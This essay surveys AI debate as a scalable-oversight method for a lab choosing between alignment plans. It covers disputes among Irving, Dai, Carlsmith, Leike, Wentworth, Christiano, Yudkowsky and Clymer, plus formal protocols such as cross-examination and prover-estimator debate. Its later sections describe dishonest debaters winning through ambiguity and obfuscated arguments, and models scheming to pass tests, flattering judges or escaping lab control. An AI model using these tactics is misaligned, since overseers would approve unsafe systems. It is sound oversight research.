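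Dai answered that decision theory was far more confusing than Irving's comparison implied. Another participant disagreed with Dai for a different reason, distinguishing questions whose true answer takes a lot of work to find from questions that have no true answer. The participant expected the first kind to cause trouble in technical subjects before philosophy, so a solution should not depend on the subject. The participant thought the second kind included questions of ethics and decision theory, where people have to deliberate about what they want. The participant agreed that poor deliberation could waste most of the value of the future, but considered this separate from the technical task of making debate work.

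### How far the replies meet the argument

Irving's proposal would help a judge who can see that a question is strange, as people often can. Someone may not know how to define manipulation for a system that predicts every reader's reaction, but still see that the ordinary concept was never meant for such a system. Noticing this is easier than finding the right definition, so Irving is right that a judge doesn't always need the better theory.

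The proposal helps less with questions that look familiar. Whether a report is deceptive sounds like something people decide every day, so a judge might apply the everyday concept without noticing that the case has changed. Physicists can describe the older theory's range in measurable quantities, such as the energies and distances at which they have tested it, but philosophers can only find a concept's limits through the counterexamples that somebody has thought of.

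UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a follow-up post on procedures that tolerate a small share of wrong human answers, met a similar objection. A commenter asked how anyone could measure that share when many of the questions have no known answers to compare against. The post's defender replied that larger and more expert teams with more time can sometimes supply better answers. Otherwise, developers could allow for as many errors as they can without stopping the system from making progress, an option the defender admitted "isn't amazing". That allowance depends on how much caution is practical for the developer, and doesn't measure how often people are wrong. The first option is better, but experts trained in one tradition may share its mistakes.

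Declining to answer also affects Plan A and Plan B. If the judge doesn't decide whether selective reporting is deception, the laboratory still has to do something. Holding the model back is Plan B, but a rival laboratory may not wait. Dai raised this early in the exchange when he asked how competitive the system was supposed to be.

Some of the problem remains even if ethics has no true answers. If there is no fact about which influence is manipulative, judges can't get that fact wrong. But they can still adopt a standard that they would have rejected if they had heard the arguments in a different order, and they may care a great deal about that.

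Dai's argument relies on the problems that philosophers have failed to solve, which are a biased sample because people tend to stop calling a subject philosophy once they know how to study it. A commenter on Dai's 2019 post made much the same point about physics. The long record of failure is therefore better evidence about the hardest questions than about the ones a laboratory is likely to meet. In a comment on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai said there was a significant chance that solving philosophy well enough for a pretty good future "isn't that hard", but he didn't want to rely on it.

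A laboratory can at least test its own debates for path dependence by giving several judges the same arguments in different orders. If the verdict changes with the order, the laboratory shouldn't act on any single verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the order is less likely to have determined it, though the judges may still share a mistake they held before the debate.

### Why bad ideas survive, and Carlsmith's answers

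A commenter on Carlsmith's earlier essay on automating alignment research explained why bad scientific ideas die while bad philosophical ideas "live forever". Scientists who are good at seeing what is true from hints and indirect evidence can keep collecting more direct evidence until the others have to give in. Defenders of plate tectonics, for example, could look for another line of evidence in the middle of the Atlantic. Philosophers with good judgement have no such way to prove that their judgement is good, so those with poor judgement can keep their reputations, rise in the profession and hire people who think as they do.

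The commenter offered no data, and "forever" is too strong, since philosophers do abandon positions. But if the explanation is even partly right, it bears on who should judge a debate, because a distinguished career in philosophy would then be weaker evidence of good judgement than one in biology. Carlsmith agreed that what matters in the end is how easily people can verify a claim.

His own answer is to postpone most of the philosophy. In the essay on human-like philosophy, which he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, he argues that people don't have to solve consciousness, ethics or decision theory before they build more capable AI. They need AI systems that follow instructions, don't go rogue, and leave people able to work on these questions later. The most dangerous behaviour, such as an AI killing people or copying itself out of the laboratory's control, is easy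 to classify as bad without sophisticated philosophy. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time and can usually recover.

Carlsmith would therefore start with empirical alignment research, then use AI systems that do it well to find better methods for checking conceptual work. Some methods would improve how people evaluate an argument, as debate is meant to do. Others would examine how the AI system arrived at the argument, by studying its internals or how its behaviour carries over to new situations. The same research could help detect scheming. He would leave the most delicate philosophical questions until these methods exist.

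This order of work suits the debate over Plan A and Plan B fairly well. Before asking a judge to define deception, the laboratory could find out when the model reports selectively, whether it does so because it expects to mislead, and whether training can stop this. If it can, the laboratory may not need the definition. Carlsmith also thinks, though he considers this more controversial, that AI systems could help build safety cases before anyone has settled the harder philosophy. Whether a technology is safe has an objective answer, and he finds it plausible that even alien species would converge on similar ways of reasoning about it.

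Manipulation is the exception. Researchers can't postpone the problem until AI systems have helped them understand it, because those systems will already be in a position to manipulate them. In a debate, the problem arises from the first round, since both debaters are trying to influence the judge.

For questions that can't wait, Carlsmith wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. He avoids calling it correct philosophy because there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. For example, current moral practice may not determine whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, but people can still care that an AI system extends their values in a way they would recognise as their own. He expects very capable systems to be able to do this. It is harder to make sure that they do it when they could reason in some other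 way.

His suggested methods include training on good examples of people applying a concept to a new case in practice, which he prefers to academic papers, and having the best human judges evaluate the results. Researchers could also let a model reflect on its ethical views in a contained setting and see what views it reaches.

Dai commented on this essay too. He doubted that human feedback, which is slow and expensive, could make AI systems good at philosophy before they overtake people at most other things. He thought human evaluations become unsafe once a system far more capable than its evaluators is optimising against them, and he found the public results of scalable oversight underwhelming. He added that a model might seem competent at philosophy while lacking something important, and that imitating human philosophy is a doubtful approach because people disagree so much that a lot of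 it must be wrong.

These objections do little to weaken Carlsmith's case for doing empirical work first, but they do count against relying on human-like philosophy to make a debate work. Somebody has to evaluate a model's reasoning to know that it reasons as people would on reflection. If the laboratory uses debate for that evaluation, it is relying on the judgement it set out to improve.

### What debate can do when a dispute stays open

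A philosophical dispute may stay open because there is no fact to find, because nobody has a method for finding the fact, or because judges apply a good method badly. Debate can help in all three cases, but the judge should treat the result differently in each.

If there is no fact to find, the debaters can show the laboratory what each option would commit it to. The debater for Plan B might point out that the laboratory would not accept a report from a human researcher who hid the failed experiments in an appendix. The laboratory could then hold the model to the same standard or explain why the cases differ. It should record the choice as its own and name the people who made it, because saying "the debate found the method safe" would present a preference as a discovery. Other people may reject the choice. Dai wrote in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that overcoming such disagreement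 seems to require a method of reflection convincing enough that everyone accepts it, which no laboratory has. The judge should also be slow to conclude that there is no fact, since philosophers often disagree about that too.

Whether the next model will deceive its users is a question of fact, but researchers have no agreed method for inferring the answer from weaker models. The debaters can look for a smaller question that researchers do know how to answer, such as whether the effect of the training has weakened with each increase in model size so far. If they find none, the judge should be free to declare the original question unresolved. The laboratory could then look for a plan that is acceptable whichever side is right, such as releasing the model to only a few users and giving it little access to other systems.

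The laboratory might also ask several AI systems to work on the question separately and see whether they agree. When a commenter suggested something similar in 2019, Dai objected that the systems could all fail on a class of problems that nobody had thought to test. Fin Moorhouse of Forethought doubts that AI systems can evaluate their own philosophy well enough. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful about AI philosophy overall, but grants that philosophical answers are generally unverifiable. Agreement among models that learned from much the same texts is weak evidence, and the laboratory would probably learn more from disagreement.

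Debate helps most when a method exists but the judge is applying it badly. Suppose the debater for Plan A cites success on five benchmarks, four of which share most of their questions. Statistically, these should not count as five independent results, but a judge may still be impressed by the number. The debater for Plan B can point out the overlap, and the judge can check it, but this will not always be enough. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight, and they question earlier results that seemed to show benefits from a simple procedure. If judges keep making the same mistake after a debater points it out, the laboratory can train them on examples with known answers or leave that step to software.

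## Ask whether the judge can recognise a good plan

Debate can help a laboratory choose an alignment plan only if people who could not write a sound plan can still recognise one. Researchers usually frame this as whether evaluation is easier than generation, meaning whether checking a piece of work takes less skill than producing it. They have argued about it for years without agreeing, which is evidence about how well people judge such questions.

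### The case that checking is easier

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, suggested that people might not be able to find a complete solution to alignment. He proposed the smaller goal of building a "minimal viable product", an AI system capable and aligned enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. People would have to check the system's work rather than solve the whole problem themselves.

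Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) gives five reasons for optimism, one of which is that evaluation is easier than generation. He calls this a very general principle and thinks it holds for alignment research too. He made the same claim about academic research in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where an audience member offered an example from cryptography. A digital signature is very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify it. Verification is easy in this case because mathematicians have defined exactly what makes a signature valid, which nobody has done for an alignment plan.

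When other researchers challenged the 2022 proposal, Leike separated two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting some good proposals would matter less, because the AI system could keep producing more. If the strong version were true, ordinary training on human feedback should be enough for a first system. Leike thought it was unlikely, though he wasn't certain it would fail for the first systems able to do useful alignment research.

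His weaker claim is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at writing them. An assistant can point out flaws that a person would not find alone. Debate relies on this version, since each debater has a reason to find the flaws in the other's case.

Leike's weaker claim only compares evaluating plans with writing them, so it can be true even if the evaluation is poor. Suppose a judge could almost never write a sound plan, but with help could catch the flaws in half of the unsound ones. The claim would be true of this judge, who would still approve the other half of the unsound plans.

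A commenter on John Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) pointed out that if checking were no easier than producing, someone who solved alignment would persuade no more people than someone with a wrong solution. The commenter thought a correct solution would persuade more. In the discussion of Leike's proposal, others replied that human researchers make honest mistakes but seldom search for a plan that looks safe and isn't. People may therefore be able to judge one another's plans well enough, but not an AI system's.

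### The case that an ignorant client cannot tell

Wentworth, an alignment researcher, expects the client's ignorance to be the main limit on outsourced thinking, however good the expert is. He compares a laboratory to the client in a comedy sketch who asks for seven red lines, all perpendicular, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. An expert tries to explain that nobody can do this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle.

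One of Wentworth's examples involves no deception. Someone asks an early language model whether people will be happy with the results of an action it has just proposed. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would follow such a question on the internet. Their boss, relieved that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone, decides to trust the answer. The inspection was accurate, but the answer had nothing to do with whether the action was good. Wentworth guesses that this mistake would be obvious to at least 30% of the people who want to outsource alignment to AI, and he expects real failures to be subtler. He worries that the people involved don't know they have failed, so they can't improve by trial and error.

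With debate, unlike with a lone expert, an opponent could explain the mistake to the boss in two sentences, and the boss could probably follow. A mistake that the boss could understand only after learning several unfamiliar ideas would be a harder case. Wentworth makes a similar point about better interfaces. He tells a story about pilots who kept retracting the landing gear by accident until someone put a small rubber wheel on its lever. That fix required knowing which mistake to prevent. Wentworth's own remedy is for the client to learn more about alignment, and he expects even partial knowledge to help.

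In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extends the argument to ordinary shopping. He believes that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that had made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He attributes most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate proposal, to how easy it is to check solutions. On his account, Christiano thinks checking is generally easy, so people can successfully delegate work, including delegating alignment research to AI.

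Several commenters who know or share Christiano's views rejected that account. They defended the claim that checking is easier than producing, which can be true even when checking is hard. A buyer can find out whether a bottle leaks without knowing how to make one. One commenter said that hidden flaws in a refrigerator count against the claim only if noticing them is harder than building a better refrigerator.

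Another commenter accused Wentworth of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". Wentworth answered that his argument needs only one such property, because if people must verify it to survive an AI system and can't, they can't safely outsource that system's alignment. His candidates include strategic deception, whether the system builds another AI, and whether it extends concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new cases as people would. This reply is more relevant to an alignment plan than the example of household goods, because a buyer can put up with a slightly bad chair, but a plan that handles everything except deception may fail completely.

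### How many convincing plans are wrong

Wentworth and Christiano had already argued about this in the discussion of Leike's proposal. Wentworth asked people to imagine every ten-page document that a human reviewer would accept as a good alignment proposal. Only some of these would actually be good, and he argued that adding a complicated requirement like this one shrinks the set of possible documents exponentially.

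Another participant gave invented numbers to show what this could mean. Take all strings of 10,000 bits, and suppose that 2^200 of them are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, of which 2^100 are correct. Then

chance that a promising proposal is correct = 2^100 / 2^200 = 2^−100

or about one in 10^30. An AI system that picked a promising proposal at random would almost certainly pick a wrong one. It would need another 100 bits of selection, each halving the set of candidates, and these would have to favour truth, since it has already used up selection for appearance. Longer evaluation helps. The participant guessed that 2^250 proposals might survive a day of thought by Christiano, 2^200 a month and 2^150 five years. But even after five years, only about one survivor in 10^15 would be correct.

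The argument depends on picking a plan at random, and nobody writes a plan that way. Christiano objected that it would apply just as well to human authors, since most of the persuasive documents they could write are also wrong. He thought people would get better estimates by imagining that they had delegated the work to unscrupulous humans. He agreed that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing the work. But in a long one, with equally well-informed critics pointing out holes, he thought "it rapidly becomes easier to just do good work".

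Wentworth replied that human authors can examine how they reached their own proposals, trust that process as well as the result, and explain the process to others. An AI system may reason so differently that faking a line of reasoning people can follow would be easier for it than using one.

Christiano's answer is a good short argument for debate, because the second debater is the well-informed critic. But it is only an intuition, and he said it depends on the length of the evaluation and the quality of the critics, both of which a laboratory can partly control. The counting argument shows why a plan's persuasiveness is poor evidence by itself, but not how often a wrong plan would survive a determined opponent.

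### Training against a panel of judges

In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a related argument about a proposal by Joshua Clymer, another alignment researcher, to hand safety work over to AI systems. He asked Clymer to explain in simple terms how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could end up with an AI system whose arguments they are right to trust.

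His example was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Suppose that in 2020 it expected human-level AI around 2050, out of social conformity and without good grounds. The foundation wants an AI system that would point this out, but can train it only on the foundation's own material. It also holds essay contests about what it is getting wrong, and its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than the foundation thinks.

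Training an AI system on these verdicts will make it write reassuring essays. Yudkowsky accepts that people can often train a system to solve a problem if they can verify the solution. But if the judges consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the system will learn to give that kind of answer, and a more capable system will find more of the judges' weaknesses. He said MIRI's own judges would face the same difficulty, so the argument does not depend on who was right about 2050.

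A debate would give the judges a second essay that attacks the winning one. Whether this helps depends on why they kept choosing badly. The second essay could correct judges who had never heard the objections. But if they had dismissed the objections because their colleagues did, both debaters would learn to appeal to that prejudice, and the honest one would still lose.

It also matters how hard the AI systems have been working to win. In the same discussion, other participants distinguished between training a model to pass a test for scheming and using the test only to accept or reject finished models. One argued that the second is much safer, because a few decisions to accept or reject give a model far less opportunity to adapt to the test. Another replied that this slows the problem without removing it, since the models that pass may just be the ones whose scheming the test can't detect.

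A laboratory that holds one debate over Plan A and Plan B is closer to the safer case, because the verdict doesn't train the debaters. But their developers have probably already trained them on human approval. A debater could also draft a thousand speeches and deliver the one it expects the judge to like best, which would bring back much of the pressure to please the judge. The person running the debate can at least limit this search.

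### Clymer's reply

Clymer answered at greater length in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* (2025). He proposes that people grade how an AI system improves its beliefs, so they don't need to know the right conclusion. Developers would give the system research questions and score whether it responds sensibly to evidence and identifies the important uncertainties. They would choose questions the graders have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policy affects university enrolment, and avoid questions such as whether guns should be legal. They would also train several systems under slightly different conditions. When the laboratory had to decide whether to release a model, these systems would do the equivalent of months of research and debate, then give a combined answer.

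In the original exchange, Clymer described a more elaborate scheme, in which an AI system that faithfully simulated three months of a top researcher's work would help build one that simulated six months, then a year, and eventually decades. Critics replied that many copies working in parallel can't always replace one mind working for longer, and that a system made of safe parts isn't always safe. Yudkowsky compared the scheme to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on. Clymer said that each step relied on trust, not control, and that he had meant the scheme as an illustration. He actually expected AI systems to gain most of their ability from tasks with checkable answers, then get some training on tasks that are hard to check. He thought the disagreement was mostly about the last stage.

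Clymer's reply therefore depends on good behaviour carrying over from tasks that people can grade to tasks that they can't. A system that has learned to make its reasoning look reasonable to people could become a flatterer as easily as an honest researcher, and he finds it plausible that AI will be very sycophantic by default. But he claims that honesty will carry over if the systems start out making an earnest effort to do their job, as most people do, and can keep one another from drifting.

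Bowkis and colleagues explain why this is hard to confirm. Suppose developers want a system that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't grade such designs reliably, so they train the system to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that the skill carries over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the system learns to predict the results of flawed tests. The developers also can't directly measure how well the skill carried over, because that would require grading the designs reliably.

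Success on other fuzzy tasks, such as writing, is also weak evidence about tasks where human approval misleads. AI systems write well, but Bowkis and colleagues note that people can recognise good writing and so can train AI systems for it directly.

Clymer proposes a test in which developers withhold everything written after 2020 from a system's training, then see whether it makes better forecasts than people or discovers the main results of alignment research from 2020 to 2025. This would provide some evidence, because the questions were open in 2020 and many now have answers. But those are the questions that a few years of work could answer, so they may be easier to check than the ones a laboratory most needs to settle. The alignment results would also be judged against what researchers accepted, so if researchers had accepted a mistake, a system that repeated it would score well. A commenter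 on Clymer's post added that the system may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and behave differently on each.

A good result on Clymer's test would be only modest evidence that a system's judgement extends to the next model's safety, though a bad result would be a good reason not to trust the system. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could either learn enough about how training generalises to predict when a skill will carry over, or get better at evaluating the hard task itself, perhaps through scalable oversight.

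### What expert disagreement says about judges

Clymer discusses the objection to his plan that both sides in AI debates will make reasonable points and the audience won't be able to tell who is right. He recalled how confused people were in 2021 about whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about takeoff speeds, meaning how quickly AI would move from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A commenter on Wentworth's 2024 post likewise suggested that people debating alignment is the closest thing anyone can observe to AI systems debating it.

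There are long written records of such debates. In late 2021 MIRI held a series of conversations between Yudkowsky, Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and others. In December 2022 Christiano spent a day discussing the subject with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. The participants had thought about alignment for years and could question each other directly, but they still had large disagreements.

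The pessimistic reading is that even experts can't tell who is right, and the exchange between Yudkowsky and Ngo supports it. Yudkowsky's case relied on the idea that any AI system able to carry out very ambitious plans must reason about consequences in a certain general way. Ngo wasn't sure the idea was clear enough to predict anything, so he asked what it had successfully predicted in advance. Yudkowsky replied that this is a fair demand of a theory of gravity but not of something like probability theory, which people trust for other reasons. They disagreed about what would count as evidence, so a judge would have had to settle that question before weighing the evidence itself.

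The records also support a more hopeful reading, that the experts lacked the structure a debate would provide. Yudkowsky objected that what Shah had summarised as his "main argument" was only an answer to Ngo's particular questions. Shah wished the conversation had spent more time on whether limited AI systems could do better alignment research than people, which seemed to him a major point of disagreement. Yudkowsky complained that optimists describe their plans too abstractly, imagining an AI system that designs advanced technology when asked how powerful it would be, but one that gives a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it would be. Debate rules could help with all of this, for example by making each side commit to one definite plan and keeping both on a single disputed point.

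In Christiano's discussion with Alfour, patient questioning cleared up a misunderstanding and led them to a narrower disagreement, which they did not resolve. Christiano proposed using AI supervisors to evaluate the plans of another AI system. Alfour doubted that the supervisors would keep up with what the planner learned. Christiano kept asking why only the planner would benefit, and it turned out that Alfour had misunderstood the proposal, in which the planner and supervisors would learn from the same data. Alfour then raised a different worry, that a well-supervised model, its tools and other models could together form a larger system that nobody had aligned. Christiano agreed in principle that a model with even pencil and paper could do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the model alone.

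This suggests that both readings are partly right. Structure can remove confusion and reveal the real disagreement, but resolving it may still require judgement. However, we can learn little from these records about how well a neutral judge would do, because all the participants were defending their own views and nobody heard both sides and gave a verdict. The records are also a biased sample, because people hold long public arguments about questions they disagree on.

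Wentworth and Christiano both know these arguments well and still disagree about delegating alignment research. The commenter on Wentworth's post inferred that they differ mainly about what happens when the debaters are much more capable than people. Better debaters would find the decisive considerations sooner and explain them more clearly, but they would also be better at making a bad consideration seem decisive, and the judge would be no more capable.

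### Finding a flaw, comparing plans and approving one

Part of the dispute arises because people use "evaluate" for several tasks of very different difficulty. The easiest is recognising a flaw that someone else has pointed out. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano argued that it is easier to recognise an attack on an encryption system than to invent one. The same is true of many objections to Plan A. A judge who would never have thought to look for leaked test questions can still understand why they matter. Leike's weaker claim is most convincing for this task, and Wentworth's arguments do little to weaken it as long as the judge knows enough to follow the objection. But a judge may also hear a sound objection and dismiss it, as Yudkowsky's panel illustrates.

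Comparing two plans is harder, because the judge has to weigh the flaws of one against the flaws of the other. In Yudkowsky's essay contest, the biased panel ranks the essays in the wrong order. Clymer's reply also relies on a comparison, since he asks only that AI advisers reach better conclusions than people would have reached without them. That is a reasonable standard for a laboratory that must act either way, but the better of two plans may still be unsafe.

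Approving a plan as good enough is harder still, because the judge has to conclude that no serious flaw remains. Wentworth's point about a single unverifiable property applies here, and so does the counting argument. Leike's strong claim, if true, would answer both, but he doubts it himself. A participant in the 2022 discussion used AES, a widely used encryption standard, to show how much work approval can take. The participant guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort that people had spent learning how to recognise a good encryption system. Even now nobody has proved that AES is secure. An alignment plan would have no comparable history of experts trying to break it, and the participant also thought cryptography was the easier subject.

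A judge may also need to know more to evaluate a whole project than to evaluate one part of it. A commenter on Wentworth's post gave the example of code review. Reading a colleague's finished code is much faster than writing it, but the reviewer often can't tell whether it was the right feature to build without knowing the plan for the whole project, and may be unable to say whether the project was right for the company. Similarly, a judge might reliably check each experiment behind Plan A and still not know whether the experiments address the right danger.

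Because Plan B is to hold the next model back, a judge who prefers Plan A is approving it as safe enough to go ahead. If the laboratory had already decided to train the model and was choosing between two methods, the judge would only need to compare them. The person running the debate should therefore tell the judge whether the verdict is meant to approve a plan or to compare two. It would also help to begin with a round in which one debater only looks for flaws in Plan A and the other only answers the objections. If the judge finds none of the objections convincing, that counts in favour of the plan, but how much depends on how likely the debater was to find a serious flaw if there was one.

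## Break the dispute into steps a person can judge

A judge who cannot tell whether Plan A is safe may still be able to tell whether one line of its test code is correct. The debaters therefore split a large claim into smaller ones, choose one to argue about, and repeat this until they reach a leaf question, which is small enough for the judge to answer directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. An AI author submits a large change to a program, and an AI reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes a single call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up which version the company runs.

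The judge never reads the whole program, so the verdict's reliability depends on how the debaters reached the leaf question. Theorists have tried to work out when debaters will find the right leaf question, mostly assuming that the judge will then answer it correctly.

### What a limited judge can decide

Suppose Alice claims that a computation of a million steps ends in a certain result, and Bob disagrees. Alice states what the computer's memory holds halfway through. If the result is wrong, at least one half contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory holds halfway through that half, and they repeat the process until a single step is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 2^20 is slightly more than a million. The judge then checks that step.

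Irving and colleagues proved a general result of this kind by replacing the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater offers an answer with supporting evidence for H to check, H can solve the problems in NP. Each further turn lets the other side respond, and with a polynomial number of turns debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limited number of turns is one example.

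Formally, for any problem L in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge H such that, for every question q,

the answer to q is yes ⇔ ∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1

Here the x's are the statements of the debater arguing for yes, and the y's are the opponent's. The formula means that this debater can choose an opening statement, then a response to whatever the opponent says, and so on, so that H accepts in the end. If the correct answer is no, the opponent instead has a strategy that leads H to reject, whatever the first debater says.

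The theorem models the judge as an algorithm that answers leaf questions without error. It also assumes optimal play, which can require unlimited computing power. In the halving example, Bob has to know which half contains the error, and finding out may be much harder than checking a step.

### Cross-examination

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people, with human judges, that revealed several ways for a dishonest debater to win. One was to exploit ambiguity. For example, the debater for Plan A might say that a new benchmark is "independent" of the old one, then claim to have meant different authors if the debate turns to who wrote the questions, or different topics if it turns to the content.

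Their remedy was cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the person running the debate saves a copy of the debater, which the opponent can later ask what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has followed, so it can't pick the most convenient meaning. A dishonest debater must either settle the details in advance, which exposes the flaw, or risk giving inconsistent answers that the opponent can show to the judge. This is easy to arrange with language models, because the laboratory can rerun the same model without the later messages.

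In theory, cross-examination also expands the set of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose supporting argument is exponentially long. This result again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who gets every small step right.

Barnes and Christiano also had to change how they scored the debaters' probabilities. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever is closer to the truth, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They switched to a rule that penalises overconfidence enough that honest probabilities score best on average.

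### Treating human judgement as something to sample

Real debaters have limited computing power, and people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to account for both in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. Their version of debate is "doubly efficient" because an honest debater needs only polynomial time to win, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the judge does far less work than either debater.

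The method models human judgement as an oracle, a source that the judge and the debaters can question without seeing how it produces its answers. Its simplest version uses cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of the argument, Bob names one step he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge needs a fixed number of human answers, however long the argument is.

In a more realistic version, the oracle gives each answer with some probability. Suppose a researcher wants to combine the published studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with clear methodological flaws. For one study, Alice estimates a 75% chance that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge sends the question to a group of human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%.

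This works well only if small shifts in human opinion don't add up to a large change in the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a constant K such that

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any human answer

The number of human answers depends on K. When Bob objects to a step, the judge draws r samples, where

d = 150K, rounded up to a whole number

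r = 192 × d² × log 100

With K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.605, so r is about 19.9 million. The proof needs this many samples so that the chance of misjudging the raters' true percentage by 1/(8d), or 1 part in 1,200, is at most 1 in 50. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5. A laboratory could raise that probability by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

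The constants behind the figure of 19.9 million raters were chosen to make the proof work, so the figure is not a sensible basis for planning a debate. The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked with the proof-verification program Lean uses different constants. More importantly, the formula includes the square of K, but the length of the argument does not appear in it. In a chain of 100 steps that must all hold, lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to about 37%. K must then be above 63, and the formula gives about 79 billion samples.

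This result assumes that each human answer to a leaf question is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and that this distribution defines what counts as correct. If most people get the question wrong, collecting more answers only measures their mistake more precisely. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the oracle is wrong on some questions.

Debate also works only if the honest debater can write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. If Plan A depends on a judgement that a model reached by recognising patterns in thousands of experiments, there may be no such argument of manageable length.

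### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The 2018 debate proposal promised to let a person judge an enormous argument while the debaters explored only a small part of it, without writing out the rest. Barnes and Christiano found that obfuscated arguments are a serious obstacle to this. A dishonest debater can support a false conclusion with a long argument whose flaw neither debater can locate.

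Suppose the debater for Plan A presents a safety argument with 10,000 steps, all of which must be right, but one is wrong. Neither debater can find the mistake, though the debater for Plan B knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false. Splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because the debater for Plan B doesn't know which half contains the mistake. If the judge checks 100 steps at random, there is a 1% chance that the faulty step is among them. Otherwise the judge sees 100 correct steps and has good reason to trust the argument.

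The debater for Plan B can truthfully say that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument of 10,000 steps, and the judge would have trouble telling the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false claim could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the opponent could explain that finding factors is much harder than running the test. But for every physics question they were studying, they thought someone could construct an obfuscated argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest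 one.

A dishonest debater can pick a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. If the claim is false, assuming it must help support the wrong answer. The debater then defends that claim with another one chosen the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

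Honest arguments can look as complicated as dishonest ones. One honest argument about a physics problem had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. At the leaf questions, which aren't broken down further, the debaters' largest disagreement was almost 100% versus 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

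Barnes and Christiano's evidence consists of worked examples. They did not measure how often obfuscation succeeds, and AI debaters might be better or worse at it than people. But the examples undermine the assumption that an opponent can easily expose a false argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust only arguments short enough to check, or robust enough that many steps would have to be false for the conclusion to be false. They thought many important decisions could not be justified by such arguments.

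### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets a debater win against an obfuscated argument without finding its flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into parts. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question with yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, then splits the claim into subclaims.
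3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. A fixed rule works out what these probabilities imply about the original claim. If they show that Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction Alice named, Alice gains points in proportion to the error. If it was off in the other direction, Alice loses points.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it. At the end, the judge answers a leaf question, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that answer.

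There is also a small opening reward that depends on how closely Bob's first estimate matches Alice's answer. The possible gains and losses grow with each round, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses once the debate reaches the judge.

Suppose Alice splits the 10,000-step argument into ten groups, then splits a group into ten, and so on, reaching single steps after four rounds. Bob knows that one step is wrong but not which one, so Bob gives each of the first ten groups a 90% chance of being sound. In the next rounds the figure rises to 99%, 99.9% and finally 99.99%. At a leaf question, Alice can say that 99.99% is too low and will usually gain 0.0001. But one time in 10,000 the step will be the wrong one and Alice will lose 0.9999, so the average gain is zero unless Alice knows where the flaw is.

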